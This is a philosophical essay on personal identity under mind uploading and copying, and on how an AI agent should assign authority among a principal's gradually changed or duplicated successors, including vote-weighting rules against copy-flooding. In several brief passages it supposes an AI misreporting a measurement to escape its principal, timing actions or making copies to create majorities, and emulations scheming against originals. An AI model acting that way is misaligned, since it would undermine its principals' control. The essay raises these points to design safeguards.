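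One could reply that survival comes in degrees, and that the treatment kills Dave slowly. Chalmers answers that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might then also be killing us. But a living brain renews itself with more living tissue, and a biological theorist can say that this is why we survive the turnover. Chalmers relies more on consciousness. If consciousness continues from each moment to the next, there is a single stream throughout, which he takes to be very strong evidence of a single person. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival.

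### Wiley and Koene's case for treating both methods alike

Wiley and Koene (2016) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that nobody can consistently accept gradual replacement and call a destructive scan death. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce artificial brains that are identical to the last atom. They compare each with an imaginary procedure, instantaneous replacement, in which artificial neurons sit beside the real ones, learn what they do, and all take over at once when a switch is flipped.

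Wiley and Koene first argue that instantaneous replacement is equivalent to a scan. The obvious difference is that a scan might produce the new brain across the room, but replacement also moves each neuron's function, by perhaps 10 to 100 microns, because an artificial neuron can't occupy the same place as the one it replaces. Over billions of neurons, these moves add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. If distance mattered, there would have to be a length at which survival suddenly failed, or a range over which the new brain housed a blend of the old person and a new one. Wiley and Koene find no good reason to believe in either. Moravec's procedure supports their argument, because it is gradual yet leaves the patient's mind running on a machine beside her.

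Wiley and Koene also compare instantaneous and slow replacement. Even a slow replacement that took 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in one day would mean replacing a million every second. Here too they see no plausible cutoff or blend. Some people say a slow procedure preserves the stream of consciousness. Wiley and Koene reply that no examination of the finished brain could detect such a difference, so the simpler theory is that speed makes no difference.

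If both comparisons hold, a person either survives both gradual replacement and scanning or survives neither. Wiley and Koene favour survival, comparing a mind to a song that remains one song however many recordings exist. Someone certain that a scan kills could use the same reasoning to conclude that gradual replacement kills too.

Their argument works against people who think distance or speed matters in itself, but less well against those who think an unbroken causal process matters. A scan is a causal process too, since the emulation has Ana's memories because her brain had them, but it has no stage at which old and new parts work together. In gradual replacement, each new part takes part in the working brain's activity before the neighbouring parts go. Chalmers thought that pointing to this difference was the pessimist's best reply. It groups instantaneous replacement with the scan,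 because neither has such a stage.

Speed would then matter because it affects how many artificial neurons spend time working with living ones. Nearly all would during a 100-day replacement, but hardly any would if the whole brain were replaced in the time it takes to have a thought. The boundary between fast and slow replacement would be vague but not arbitrary. Chalmers accepts that the case for continuous consciousness is less secure once large chunks of the brain change from moment to moment.

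Wiley and Koene doubt that two materially identical brains could belong to different people. They are right that examining the finished brain wouldn't reveal whose it is, although a surgical log might. But a perfect forgery of a painting is still a forgery, even though it differs from the original only in its history, so history can matter to identity. This example doesn't show that new parts working alongside old neurons is the kind of history that keeps a person alive. Anyone who thinks it is must explain why without relying only on the intuition that Wiley and Koene are challenging.

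The two methods also differ in a practical way that Wiley and Koene deliberately set aside. During gradual replacement, someone can ask Ana whether she wants to continue and who should direct her AI if she changes, but nobody can ask the living woman anything after a destructive scan.

### The combined spectrum

Arguments that proceed by small steps may seem to share the flaw of the heap puzzle, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to make a difference. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, whereas people disagree about whether the uploaded person differs from the original at all. Their reply depends on the assumption that the replacement parts work perfectly. With imperfect parts, the person at the end might be plainly different from the person at the start.

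Parfit devised both kinds of series. In his Physical Spectrum, as Parfit (1987) later described it, exact duplicates replace some proportion of his cells, from none to all, so the resulting person is always just like him. In the Combined Spectrum, his psychology changes too. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this spectrum in steps of 1 per cent, ending with a person who has the body and mind of the film star Greta Garbo. Parfit thought it obvious that this last person would not be him.

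So either the series contains a sharp line, where a few cells and a memory or two determine whether he lives or dies, or it has a middle range in which the question of whether he survives has no answer. Parfit chose the second option and called the question "empty" in those cases, because someone who knew which cells and memories had changed would already know everything that had happened.

Pomona College's *Parfit’s combined spectrum*, a page of course notes, presents the series as a reply to Williams, who held that such questions must have definite answers. The reply is strong, because the alternative is a line that nobody could ever find. But it doesn't tell anyone in the middle of the series what to expect tomorrow, which is what troubled Williams. Ana's AI can't leave the question unanswered either, because if someone from the middle of the series tells it to sell her shares, it has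 to sell them or not.

### A hundred steps that each keep 99 per cent

Real replacement parts would probably be good but imperfect. Suppose a surgeon replaces a hundredth of Ana's brain each month, and each operation keeps 99 per cent of the remaining psychological connections and loses the rest at random. After n months, 0.99ⁿ of the original connections would be left. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can yet do the surgery or count the connections.

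| Months | Kept since the month before | Kept since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 25 | 99% | 78% |
| 50 | 99% | 61% |
| 75 | 99% | 47% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

Every neighbouring pair easily passes Parfit's test for strong connectedness, which requires only about half of the connections to hold. The chain is therefore unbroken, and by the standard of psychological continuity the woman at month 100 is Ana, even though only about 37 per cent of her original connections survive.

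The result depends heavily on the quality of each operation. If each one preserved 99.9 per cent of the connections, about 90 per cent would survive all 100 months, but if each preserved 98 per cent, only about 13 per cent would. A clinic that checked every step but couldn't tell a 98 per cent operation from a 99.9 per cent one wouldn't know which of these outcomes it was producing.

### Rules for an AI whose principal is changing

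Ana could choose a rule for her authority before the first operation, while nobody disputes who she is.

She could tell the AI to keep obeying her for as long as each month's operation passes. Her authority would then never lapse. But the rule doesn't limit the total change. Another 100 months at the same rate would leave about 13 per cent of her original connections, and the AI would still obey, even if someone had made some of the changes on purpose. The clinic would be the obvious choice to check the operations, because it can compare each part with the tissue it replaces, but it would be checking its own work.

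A fixed threshold would limit the drift. If the AI obeyed only someone with at least half of Ana's original connections, her authority would end at month 69. The threshold can be useful even if it is arbitrary, as a voting age is, and nobody has to believe that Ana dies that month. But it would be harsh on Ana, who might feel just as she did in month 68 and find that her AI no longer obeyed her.

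Ordinary forgetting could eventually put her below the threshold without any surgery, so the threshold would have to allow for what people normally forget over the same period, which nobody has measured. If the AI did the counting, it could release itself from its principal by estimating 49 per cent instead of 51. An independent examiner would remove that temptation but would gain the power to end her status as principal.

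Ana's authority could instead shrink by degrees, which fits the view that survival is a matter of degree. An AI can't carry out 61 per cent of an order, so in practice she would lose authority over one kind of decision after another. At month 50 she might still pay bills but need her sister's agreement to sell the house. This avoids a sudden cutoff, but someone has to measure her continually and someone has to receive the authority she loses. Otherwise the AI gains discretion every month. Ana should probably keep full power to stop the AI throughout, because partial power to stop it would be useless to her.

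The remaining possibility is to reconfirm her authority at intervals, say every ten months. If each check compared her with her state at the previous one, she would pass all ten, because about 90 per cent of her connections survive any ten months, but she would finish with 37 per cent of her original connections. A check against the original would catch this drift, but it needs a pass mark, which brings back the difficulties of a threshold.

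Ana can't perform this check alone, because a faulty part might impair her ability to notice the fault. Her family could help, but Chalmers expects most people to be convinced that friends and relatives who behave normally after partial uploading are still conscious and still themselves. An outside examiner would be better placed, given records of Ana's memories and wishes from before the first operation that neither the clinic nor the AI could alter. Examinations would cost money and interrupt her affairs, and the AI could go up to ten months at a time obeying someone whom nobody had checked. But if Ana failed at month 40, she would still have 60 per cent of her biological brain and could refuse the next operation.

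## Arguments about two copies with one claim to authority

Unlike gradual replacement, a scan that leaves Ana unharmed produces two candidates at once. A laboratory scans her brain on Monday morning. By noon she is at home, and an emulation with all her memories up to the scan is running on the laboratory's computers. An hour later the AI receives two messages about her shares. Biological Ana writes "sell" and the emulation writes "keep". Both remember setting up the AI and sign as Ana in good faith.

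### Why they can't both be Ana

Fission happens when one person gives rise to two or more simultaneous candidates with equally good claims to be that person. If the woman at home and the emulation are both identical to the woman who entered the scanner, they must be identical to each other. But the woman at home is in a kitchen and wants to sell, while the emulation is on a computer and doesn't, so they are not identical. At most one of them is therefore the woman who entered the scanner.

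Perry (1972) makes the same point with a hospital story in which two patients wake up with duplicates of a third man's brain. Whoever they are, "they are not each other", since one is lying down and the other is sitting up.

This reasoning doesn't show which candidate is Ana, or whether either is. Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) uses a harder case from David Wiggins. A surgeon divides a man's brain and puts each half into a new body, and both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. People have survived with half their brains destroyed, so the man would presumably survive if the surgeon transplanted one half and destroyed the other. Parfit argues that it is hard to see how transplanting the second half as well could kill him.

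Yet the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make the man one of the resulting people rather than the other. Saying that he is both has strange consequences. If the two fought a duel, we would have to ask whether three people were fighting, one on each side and one on both, and whether a fatal shot was both a murder and a suicide.

Whether Ana's harmless scan is a case of fission depends on one's theory of persons. If remaining Ana requires keeping the same brain or being the same animal, only the woman at home has a good claim. If any reliable cause of psychological continuity is enough, the emulation's claim is just as good. Under nearly any theory, two emulations started from one destructive scan would have equal claims.

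### What the main answers imply for the AI

One answer is that Ana stopped existing when the second candidate appeared. This would follow from a strict rule that a later person is Ana only if nobody else is psychologically continuous with her. Under Harms's rule for a principal's death, the AI would then leave a message and shut down, even though Ana was in her kitchen telling it to sell. A thief who stole a scan of Ana could therefore disable the AI by running the scan for a minute.

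Parfit treats non-branching continuity as sufficient but not necessary for identity, and he thinks it absurd to regard division as death. He compares someone who holds that view to a man who hears of a drug that would double his remaining years and thinks taking it would kill him. The only difference is that after division the extra years run at the same time.

Another answer is to favor one candidate. Parfit (1993) allows that someone could think it matters greatly whether continuity has its normal cause, the continued existence of enough of the brain. That would give an AI a principled reason to obey the woman at home, but it wouldn't help the AI choose between two emulations, since neither has the brain. The AI could obey whichever emulation the laboratory started first, but being started first isn't evidence that an emulation is Ana.

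On the multiple occupancy view, two people entered the scanner. David Lewis, its best-known defender, thought that a person extends through time as a road extends through space, and is made up of short-lived stages. A person's stages are all related to one another in the way that matters for survival, such as by psychological continuity, and the person includes every stage that is related in this way to all the rest. Biological Ana's stages after the scan aren't related in this way to the emulation's, so they belong to two different people, who share every stage before the scan.

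*Lewis and multiple occupancy*, a page of Pomona College course notes, compares the two people to two roads that share a stretch of asphalt. Someone who walks across that stretch would normally say she had crossed one road. Similarly, we can say that one person was in the scanner if we count people by what they were at the time. This breaks no rule of logic, because each later person was there all along and they are different people.

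In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objects that Lewis's account gives people the wrong kind of survival. Suppose biological Ana dies a week after the scan and the emulation runs for fifty years. Lewis can say that the shared stage on Monday morning belonged to someone with fifty years ahead of her. But that person is the emulation, and biological Ana still has only a week. Parfit also finds it odd to count two people before the scan because of what happens after it. He compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

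Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that the shared stage did the thinking for both people, so neither could have wanted anything separately. Before the scan, a wish to survive could only have been plural, either the weak "let at least one of us survive" or the strong "let all of us survive". He thinks people mainly have the weak wish. His example is insurance in which someone records your mind from time to time and, if you die in an accident, plays the latest recording into a new body. Anyone who would be fairly content with that mainly has the weak wish.

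The same distinction could apply to an order that Ana gave on Sunday, such as "keep obeying me". On the strong reading, the AI must obey both of her successors, which it can't do when one says "sell" and the other says "keep". On the weak reading, obeying either one is enough, so the AI may choose whichever order it prefers. Lewis was discussing wishes about survival, not instructions to an agent, and his view gives no reason to prefer one successor's order.

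Multiple occupancy also makes counting people awkward. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* describes six people sharing a pie, one of whom is due to be split into a hundred next week. If those hundred people already exist and share one body, anyone who wants the greatest total happiness should give them the whole pie. On the paper's invented numbers, the other five lose 160 units of enjoyment and the hundred gain 3,100. An AI that counted its principals this way would have to give Ana more weight on Sunday because of copies planned for Monday.

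Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, argues that the view is compatible with ordinary morality, defending it against Jacob Ross's more general charge that nobody can accommodate fission without giving up basic ethical intuitions.

Parfit argues that identity isn't what matters, and that Ana can survive as two people without being either of them. Each can have a full life that continues hers, and neither loses anything because the other exists. But they can't both have the final say over one AI or the same shares.

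### Rules for "sell" and "keep"

Giving biological Ana priority settles what the AI should do about the shares. Under any other answer, the AI needs a rule for conflicting orders. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating agents that serve different people, lists three ways to resolve a conflict when no principal has authority over the others: the principals can agree, follow a policy they adopted beforehand, or go to an arbiter they all accept. Law may offer limited guidance, since Kolt quotes the view that agency law focuses more on an agent's duty to a given principal than on conflicts among principals.

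The AI should probably begin by finding out why they disagree, because an hour ago they had the same mind. If biological Ana read about a fraud at the company on her way home, the AI can tell the emulation, which may well change its order. But if she needs cash for a new roof while the emulation relies on the dividends to pay for its computer, they have a conflict of interest that sharing information won't remove.

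It may also give them a reason to mislead the AI. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to learn what several people want and then maximise the sum of their payoffs. One of those people can gain by misrepresenting her preferences. In one version, people first show their preferences by choosing among options, and they are less tempted to mislead because a deliberately bad choice lowers their own payoff. The emulation loses nothing by sending a message to Ana's AI, so it could claim that a sale would ruin it when the sale would only be inconvenient.

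The table applies six possible rules to the shares and to a case where the emulation tells the AI to stop all work and biological Ana tells it to carry on.

| Rule | "Sell" against "keep" | "Stop" against "carry on" |
|---|---|---|
| Biological original only | Sells | Carries on |
| Latest order | Obeys whoever wrote last | Obeys whoever wrote last |
| Unanimity | Keeps, since they haven't agreed to sell | Carries on |
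| Majority | Tie | Tie |
| Separate domains | Obeys whoever is in charge of the shares | Stops only work in the emulation's domain |
| Any copy may stop the AI, and all must agree to widen its powers | Keeps, if the emulation may block a sale | Stops |

Obeying only the biological original is the easiest rule to apply. But if biological Ana told the AI to stop paying for the emulation's computer, an AI following this rule would end the existence of someone who, on some theories, has as good a claim to be Ana as she does. The rule also leaves the AI with no principal when she dies.

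Following the latest order makes sense when one person has changed her mind, but here neither Ana has, and the two could keep reversing each other's orders indefinitely. If the emulation ran a hundred times faster than a brain, it would have about four days to think in every hour and could answer each of biological Ana's messages almost at once. The AI could also influence the outcome by acting just after it received the order it preferred.

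Requiring unanimity favours whoever wants nothing to change. The emulation wants to keep the shares, so it gets its way without persuading anyone. If Ana had scheduled a sale before the scan, the same rule would favour biological Ana, because both of them would have to agree to cancel it. So the result depends on the default, and an AI that manages someone's affairs sets many of the defaults. Requiring unanimity for a shutdown is worse, because the AI could keep running with the support of only one of them.

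Two copies cannot settle a disagreement between themselves by majority vote. Letting a third copy break the tie would reward whoever can make copies, and it raises the separate problem of how much weight many copies should get.

Giving each copy its own domain is more promising. Parfit suggests that a man about to divide could plan for one of the resulting people to continue his career and for the other to try something new. This works only if he can tell them apart in advance and has reason to think that neither will change its mind. Ana can easily meet the first condition, since one successor will be in her body. She might put biological Ana in charge of the house and the emulation in charge of her online business, ideally in an agreement made before the scan.

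Money is harder to divide by subject, because the shares could pay for both the roof and the computer. The AI would also have to decide which domain a disputed order belonged to. Ana could reduce the overlap by splitting the shares and giving the emulation its own AI, so that each AI had one principal.

Under the last rule, any copy can stop the AI, but all the copies must agree before it gets new powers, such as access to another bank account. This protects Ana if someone edits or steals a copy, because that copy can interrupt the AI's work but can't give it more freedom. The rule also removes the AI's usual reason to recognise an extra, more lenient copy, because that copy couldn't expand the AI's powers alone and would be one more person able to stop it. The AI could still gain by refusing to recognise a strict copy.

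The rule's main weakness is that stopping the AI can cause harm. The emulation could halt the payments for biological Ana's medical care until she gave up the shares. Somebody also has to decide who can restart the AI. If restarting requires everyone's agreement, one resentful copy can shut it down for good, but if any copy can restart it, any other copy can reverse an order to stop. More copies would make the problem worse. If each of a hundred copies independently stopped the AI on one day in a hundred, at least one would stop it on about 63 per cent of days.

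I would have the rule stop only new or irreversible actions and let essential payments continue. That still leaves a choice about the shares, since selling them may be irreversible and waiting could cost Ana most of their value.

### The copy as a deputy

Treating the emulation as biological Ana's deputy, rather than as a second principal, would avoid much of this trouble. A deputy could give the AI orders on her behalf but could not overrule her. This arrangement could fit into Potham and Harms's proposal for AIs that empower human principals, without anyone having to decide whether an emulation counts as human.

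Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes what would make such a deputy trustworthy. Wyeth defines weak upload sufficiency as the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that the two can be almost perfectly aligned, even to the point where the emulation acts as an agent of the original's pre-upload desires. He is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one is approximately true of some people but not all. He offers no experiments and relies partly on how he expects he would feel about his own original.

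Even a deputy that met the strong definition could resist biological Ana, because the definition ties it to what Ana wanted before the scan. If she wanted to keep the shares on Monday morning but changed her mind at lunch, the deputy would still say "keep". So the arrangement needs a separate rule that biological Ana can overrule or dismiss the deputy at any time.

The more serious objection is that the emulation would have its own interests. It remembers buying the shares, and from its point of view biological Ana may have taken over its life. Wyeth accepts that an emulation might scheme against its original if forced to work constantly for no reward, and that torture could turn almost any emulation against its original. One commenter on his essay worries that people could run emulations on private servers and do whatever they liked to them undetected. An AI taking orders from Ana's deputy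 would therefore need some assurance about who controlled the computer running the deputy.

Ana can't remove the conflict just by resolving beforehand that her emulation will be loyal, because if she would resent being a deputy, so would her emulation. Parfit describes a man torn between duty and desire who hopes to divide into two people, so that one can do his duty while the other does what he wants. This wouldn't work, because the one assigned the duty would be just as torn.

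How much this matters depends on the decision. Wyeth distinguishes values by how indexical they are, meaning how far they refer to a particular person, place and time. If Ana wants a charity to have her money, her emulation probably wants that too, so it can safely arrange the donation. If she wants to live in her house, the emulation may want the house for itself. An emulation is least reliable as a deputy when it and the original want the same thing and only one can have it, as with the shares.

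### Whether drifting apart should end shared authority

An hour after the scan, either candidate's opinion is good evidence of what the other would think, but that evidence will weaken. In Parfit's terms, they share a past self but are not the same self as each other, and each will have fewer direct connections to that past self as time passes.

The two copies could drift at very different rates if one runs faster than the other. If a mind lost as many connections in a month of experience as in a month of surgery in the gradual replacement example, an emulation running a hundred times faster than a brain would go through that example's whole decline, from 99 per cent to 37 per cent, in biological Ana's first month.

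Wyeth expects an emulation to drift unless someone works to prevent it, and thinks it would have to keep studying its original just to understand her goals. When a commenter argued that a faster copy would soon have different values, he answered that people usually endorse the way their values change. The commenter replied that this is mostly because we judge the changes by our current values. That seems fair, and in any case the emulation's approval of its new values wouldn't show that biological Ana shared them.

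Still, drift alone can't be a reason to take away someone's authority. Biological Ana is also drifting away from Monday's Ana, if more slowly, and nobody thinks she should lose control of her own affairs because she has changed since her thirties. But the emulation, as a deputy, has authority only because it is a good guide to what she wants, so drift that makes it a poor guide removes the reason for its authority.

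The emulation's authority as biological Ana's deputy could expire unless she renewed it. The time limit should be measured in the emulation's own experience, since an emulation running at a hundred times normal speed would experience a year in less than four days. A time limit avoids having to measure the psychological connections between the emulation and Ana, though it would sometimes remove a deputy that was still reliable. An emulation that lost the power to give orders could keep its protection against biological Ana telling the AI to switch it off.

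Two emulations from a destructive scan are harder to deal with, because neither is the other's deputy. If they diverge, it makes more sense to divide the shares and give each emulation its own AI than to disqualify one of them. They might also limit how far they diverge by merging periodically, like the beings Parfit imagines, which divide every spring and fuse every autumn. In his account of fusion, compatible desires survive together and incompatible desires of equal strength cancel out. If one emulation wanted to sell the shares and the other wanted equally strongly to keep them, the merged Ana might not care which happened.

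## Incentive analysis of how much weight many copies should get

In 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI, published a short story about a villain who tries to take over the future by copying himself. In the story, an AI is about to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, giving every human equal weight, and then act on the result. The villain can scan brains, but his emulations run too slowly to help him build a rival AI in time. So he decides to outnumber everyone else, assuming that uploads count as human.

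He has storage for only a few hundred uploads. But a trillion identical files compress to little more than the size of one, so he can store a trillion copies of himself. In case the AI treats identical copies as one person, he gives each a slightly different experience before adding it to the archive. The differences are small enough that the archive still fits.

The eight billion other people, each counting once, would together have 8 billion shares out of 1,008 billion, or about 0.8 per cent. Just over eight billion copies would have been enough to give the villain a majority, and about 792 billion would have brought everyone else down to 1 per cent.

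The copies would help him if he wants everyone to live under his religion, since they all want the same thing and it doesn't matter which of them gets the credit. If he wants to rule personally, they would be a trillion rivals, because each would want to be the one in charge. Dai meant the story as evidence against adding up people's preferences in general, not only against one plan for an AI.

An AI with several copies of Ana as principals would face the same problem on a smaller scale. One approach is incentive analysis, which means predicting how people would act under a rule, assuming they do whatever it rewards. This doesn't require first deciding whether the copies are Ana.

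### What an extra copy is worth

If one side has n copies and everyone else has m, equal counting gives that side n/(n+m) of the weight. One more copy increases that share by m/((n+m)(n+m+1)), which is about an eight-billionth for one person among eight billion but a sixth for one of two Anas, enough to turn a tie into a majority. A small group of principals is therefore far more vulnerable to copying than a national electorate, and an AI that could make the copies itself could create whichever majority it wanted.

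The other Ana would presumably respond with copies of her own. Suppose the AI divides $100,000 of shares between two branches in proportion to what each spends on copies. If a branch spends x and its rival spends y, the branch ends up with 100,000·x/(x+y) − x. This is greatest when 100,000·y/(x+y)² = 1, so if both branches choose their best response, each spends $25,000. They end up with equal numbers of copies, so each gets half the shares, as it would have without any copying, but together they have spent $50,000. A branch that couldn't afford $25,000 would get less than half the shares.

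A voting rule that made extra votes useless would spare the AI from having to find out who was a copy of whom. Researchers have looked for such rules for online polls, where one person can open many accounts. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* shows that if a rule treats all options alike and nobody ever gains by casting extra votes or staying away, it must be a lottery. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random, adopts whichever one every voter prefers, and flips a fair coin if the voters disagree. If the only options are "sell" and "keep", a single dissenting copy turns the decision into a coin toss.

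*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) excludes lotteries but guards only against someone who casts the same vote repeatedly. Suppose a voter adds a second vote identical to her first. She can't like the new outcome better, because the rule guards against duplicates, and she can't like it less, because the rule requires that nobody loses by voting. She is never indifferent between two options, so the outcome must be the same. This reasoning applies to each further duplicate, so a million votes for "sell" count exactly as much as one.

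Bonifacio and Fioravanti also prove that no such rule can treat all the options alike. If the options are "sell" and "keep", one of them has to be the default. Requiring unanimity from the two Anas had this drawback, and no other rule of this kind would have avoided it. For an AI to give any weight to the number of claimants, it has to know where they came from or make each extra vote expensive.

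### One share for each original

In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley proposes counting by original biological individual. Ana and all her emulations would share one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. If a scan destroys her brain, her emulation inherits all three. Dearnaley argues that uploads would have human desires and would resent being second-class citizens, so a society that allows uploading has to count them somehow. He thinks people could accept counting by original body as fair.

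This rule defeats Dai's villain, whose trillion copies would share one eight-billionth of the weight. But it seems a mistake to treat votes, rights and moral worth alike. Ana's descendants can divide a vote, but they can't usefully divide a right not to be tortured. If a hundred copies shared one unit of moral worth, torturing one would be only a hundredth as wrong as torturing Ana. In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulations, one contributor points out that a hundredth of someone's property and guaranteed income might be too little to survive on. The argument from incentives is strongest for power over shared decisions, and the rule works better if it covers only that.

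A person could also lose voting weight because somebody else copied them. A thief who ran 99 emulations from a stolen scan of Ana could leave her with 1 per cent of her own vote. Dearnaley's definition of an upload includes a sufficiently accurate model trained on data about a person, so the thief might not need a scan.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a version that avoids this in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They expect that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, societies would change their constitutions to stop elections going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible change would require the creator of the duplicates to share their own voting power with them. They have in mind people who copy themselves, and in that case the result is the same as under Dearnaley's rule. If a thief makes the copies, though, the thief has to share their votes and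 Ana keeps hers.

Either version could give copies a reason to delete one another. If a deleted copy's share passes to the survivors, the last of a hundred copies goes from 1 per cent of Ana's vote to all of it. The AI could instead count a deleted copy as a permanent vote for no change. This would remove most of the gain from deleting other copies, except for a copy that wanted no change.

### How Ana's share divides when a copy forks again

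Dearnaley leaves open how the descendants of one original should split their share, and the incentive to copy can return among those descendants. Suppose Ana splits into A and B, and A then splits into A1 and A2. If A1, A2 and B count equally, A's branch rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and with nine copies it would have 9/10. B's share shrinks although she did nothing and nobody changed their mind.

A contributor to *Ideas wanted* suggests that anyone who makes a copy should split their voting power with it. If A forks into A1 and A2, each has 1/4 and B keeps 1/2. Under this per-branch counting, A's branch stays at 1/2 however often it forks, so forking never increases its voting power.

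However, the shares depend on the order of the forks. If A2 splits again, the three members of A's branch have 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If A had split three ways at once, they would have 1/6 each. In both cases, the three emulations might be an hour old and almost exactly alike. A laboratory could produce either result by choosing whether to start all three from one file or to copy a copy, so whoever keeps the records could decide which emulation gets twice the weight of each of the others.

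Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, found the same conflict in a more general setting. They wanted to weight a set of items, such as the tests in an AI benchmark, so that near-duplicates share weight. In their example, one item is far from three others that are close together. Suppose a cluster of near-copies must always have about the same total weight as a single item in its place. If two of the three nearly coincide, they get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4, but if the three are equally spaced, they get 1/6 each. These differences remain even as all three items become almost identical. So no rule can hold every cluster's total steady, treat symmetrical items alike and give near-copies nearly equal weight.

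Berriaud and Wattenhofer dropped the requirement on clusters and asked only that a new copy leave the weights of distant items almost unchanged. For Ana's descendants, if B is distant enough, B would keep about 1/2 and the three near-identical copies would have about 1/6 each, whatever order they forked in.

### Weight by dissimilarity

A rule of this kind depends only on how similar the candidates are, so it doesn't need a family tree. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) develops one for social media, where a campaign can post thousands of variations on a single claim. Given a measure of the distance between any two posts, the method links every pair within a chosen radius of each other. Posts that are linked to each other and to all the same neighbours form a group. In the simplest version, every group gets equal weight, split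 equally among its members. The method repeats this for every radius from zero up to a cutoff and averages the results.

Suppose B is further than the cutoff from both A1 and A2, and the distance between A1 and A2 is a fraction x of the cutoff. At radii smaller than that distance there are three groups, so A's branch gets 2/3 of the weight. At larger radii A1 and A2 form one group, and the branch gets 1/2. If every radius up to the cutoff counts equally, the branch's average weight is 1/2 + x/6. Fresh copies, with x at 0.02, would share 50.3 per cent. Copies that had drifted halfway to the cutoff would share 58.3 per cent, and those that had reached it would share the full 2/3. The rule therefore shifts from per-branch to per-copy counting as the copies become different people, which seems about right.

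Berriaud and colleagues also prove that a set of near-copies can't exceed a certain total weight, however many there are. An attacker can get past the limit only by making the copies less alike. The guarantee is useful if that is hard to do, but with emulations it might be very easy. Dai's villain already gave each copy its own experience. He could also change each one's favourite colour, taste in music and memories of a childhood pet without changing anything that affects how it votes. If the distance measure included those traits, he would have a trillion apparently different supporters.

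The rule could instead measure only the values that bear on the decision, but then it would penalise honest agreement. Suppose 90 unrelated people want to sell for the same reason, and ten others want to keep for ten unrelated reasons. A rule that grouped people only by their reasons would put the 90 in one group and each of the ten in a separate group, so the 90 together would get 1/11 of the weight.

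Similarity weighting also allows a new kind of attack. Someone could start 99 near-copies of B that differ from her only in what they think about the sale, which would leave B with about a hundredth of her branch's weight. Berriaud and colleagues guarantee that every item's weight stays above zero, but B's weight could still be too small to matter.

### Weight by computing time

If weight were based on computing time, Dai's archive would get none, because stored copies don't run. Dividing a fixed amount of computing among more copies wouldn't gain him any weight either, since nine emulations at normal speed would count the same as one at nine times normal speed.

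There is also an ethical case for the rule. A contributor to *Ideas wanted* asks whether an emulation running at ten times normal speed should have ten times the voting power, since a four-year term of government would last forty years for it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, argue that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects her interests. Together, these suggest that a fast emulation should have more say over decisions whose effects it will experience for subjectively longer.

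The reply in *Ideas wanted* was that the rule gives more power to the rich if money buys speed. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than ours. If a single emulation of Ana ran at a thousand times normal speed, biological Ana would have about 0.1 per cent of the say over her own affairs.

It is also unclear what to count. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) notes that engineers might make an emulation much more efficient. If the AI counted processor operations, the improved emulation would lose weight even though its experience was the same, and inefficient software would be an advantage.

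Counting future computing time would be circular in the dispute over Ana's shares. The dividends pay for the emulation's computer, so how long it will run depends on the decision it is voting on. Angell and Huseby's principle avoids counting computer operations, but people could gain voting weight by deliberately making themselves more affected. For example, the emulation might borrow against the shares so that a sale would ruin it.

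The table shows how A could change her branch's share under each rule, starting from 1/2. "Near-copies" are almost identical to one another, while "different copies" have drifted past the cutoff. Every copy runs at normal speed on its own computer.

| Rule | A makes nine near-copies | A runs nine times faster | A becomes nine different copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share per copy | 9/10 | 1/2 | 9/10 |
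| Per branch | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Computing time | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Dissimilarity | Just over 1/2 | 1/2 | 9/10 |

### Copies that have lived apart for a long time

Per-branch counting resists everything in the table, but its result in the last column is hard to defend. Nine people who may by then have little in common each get a ninth of B's weight because of a fork years earlier.

Shulman and Bostrom state that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in how they came into existence. This principle supports giving such copies full standing. Suppose A1 has spent twenty years on her own, with a new career, new friends and different politics. If she had been born rather than copied, nobody would question her right to a vote. Identical twins each get a vote, even though they start as one embryo.

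Bostrom and Shulman add that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. Society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them. They argue that once people can manufacture minds that reliably support any cause, we must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the manufacturing. Shulman and Bostrom test whether such limits are fair by asking what we would accept for humans. They expect that if people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, societies would restrict the practice, perhaps with quotas or by making parents post a bond for each child's needs.

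Regulating the creation of copies has the advantage that every lawful copy could eventually have a full vote. One contributor to *Ideas wanted* would grant it after the copy has had time to diverge. Others reply that people could easily cheat a test requiring a certain percentage of divergence, and that designers could make emulations that never diverged. A waiting period is easier to check. Dearnaley has suggested elsewhere that copying shouldn't be a much faster, cheaper or more predictable way to get a new voter than raising a child to 18.

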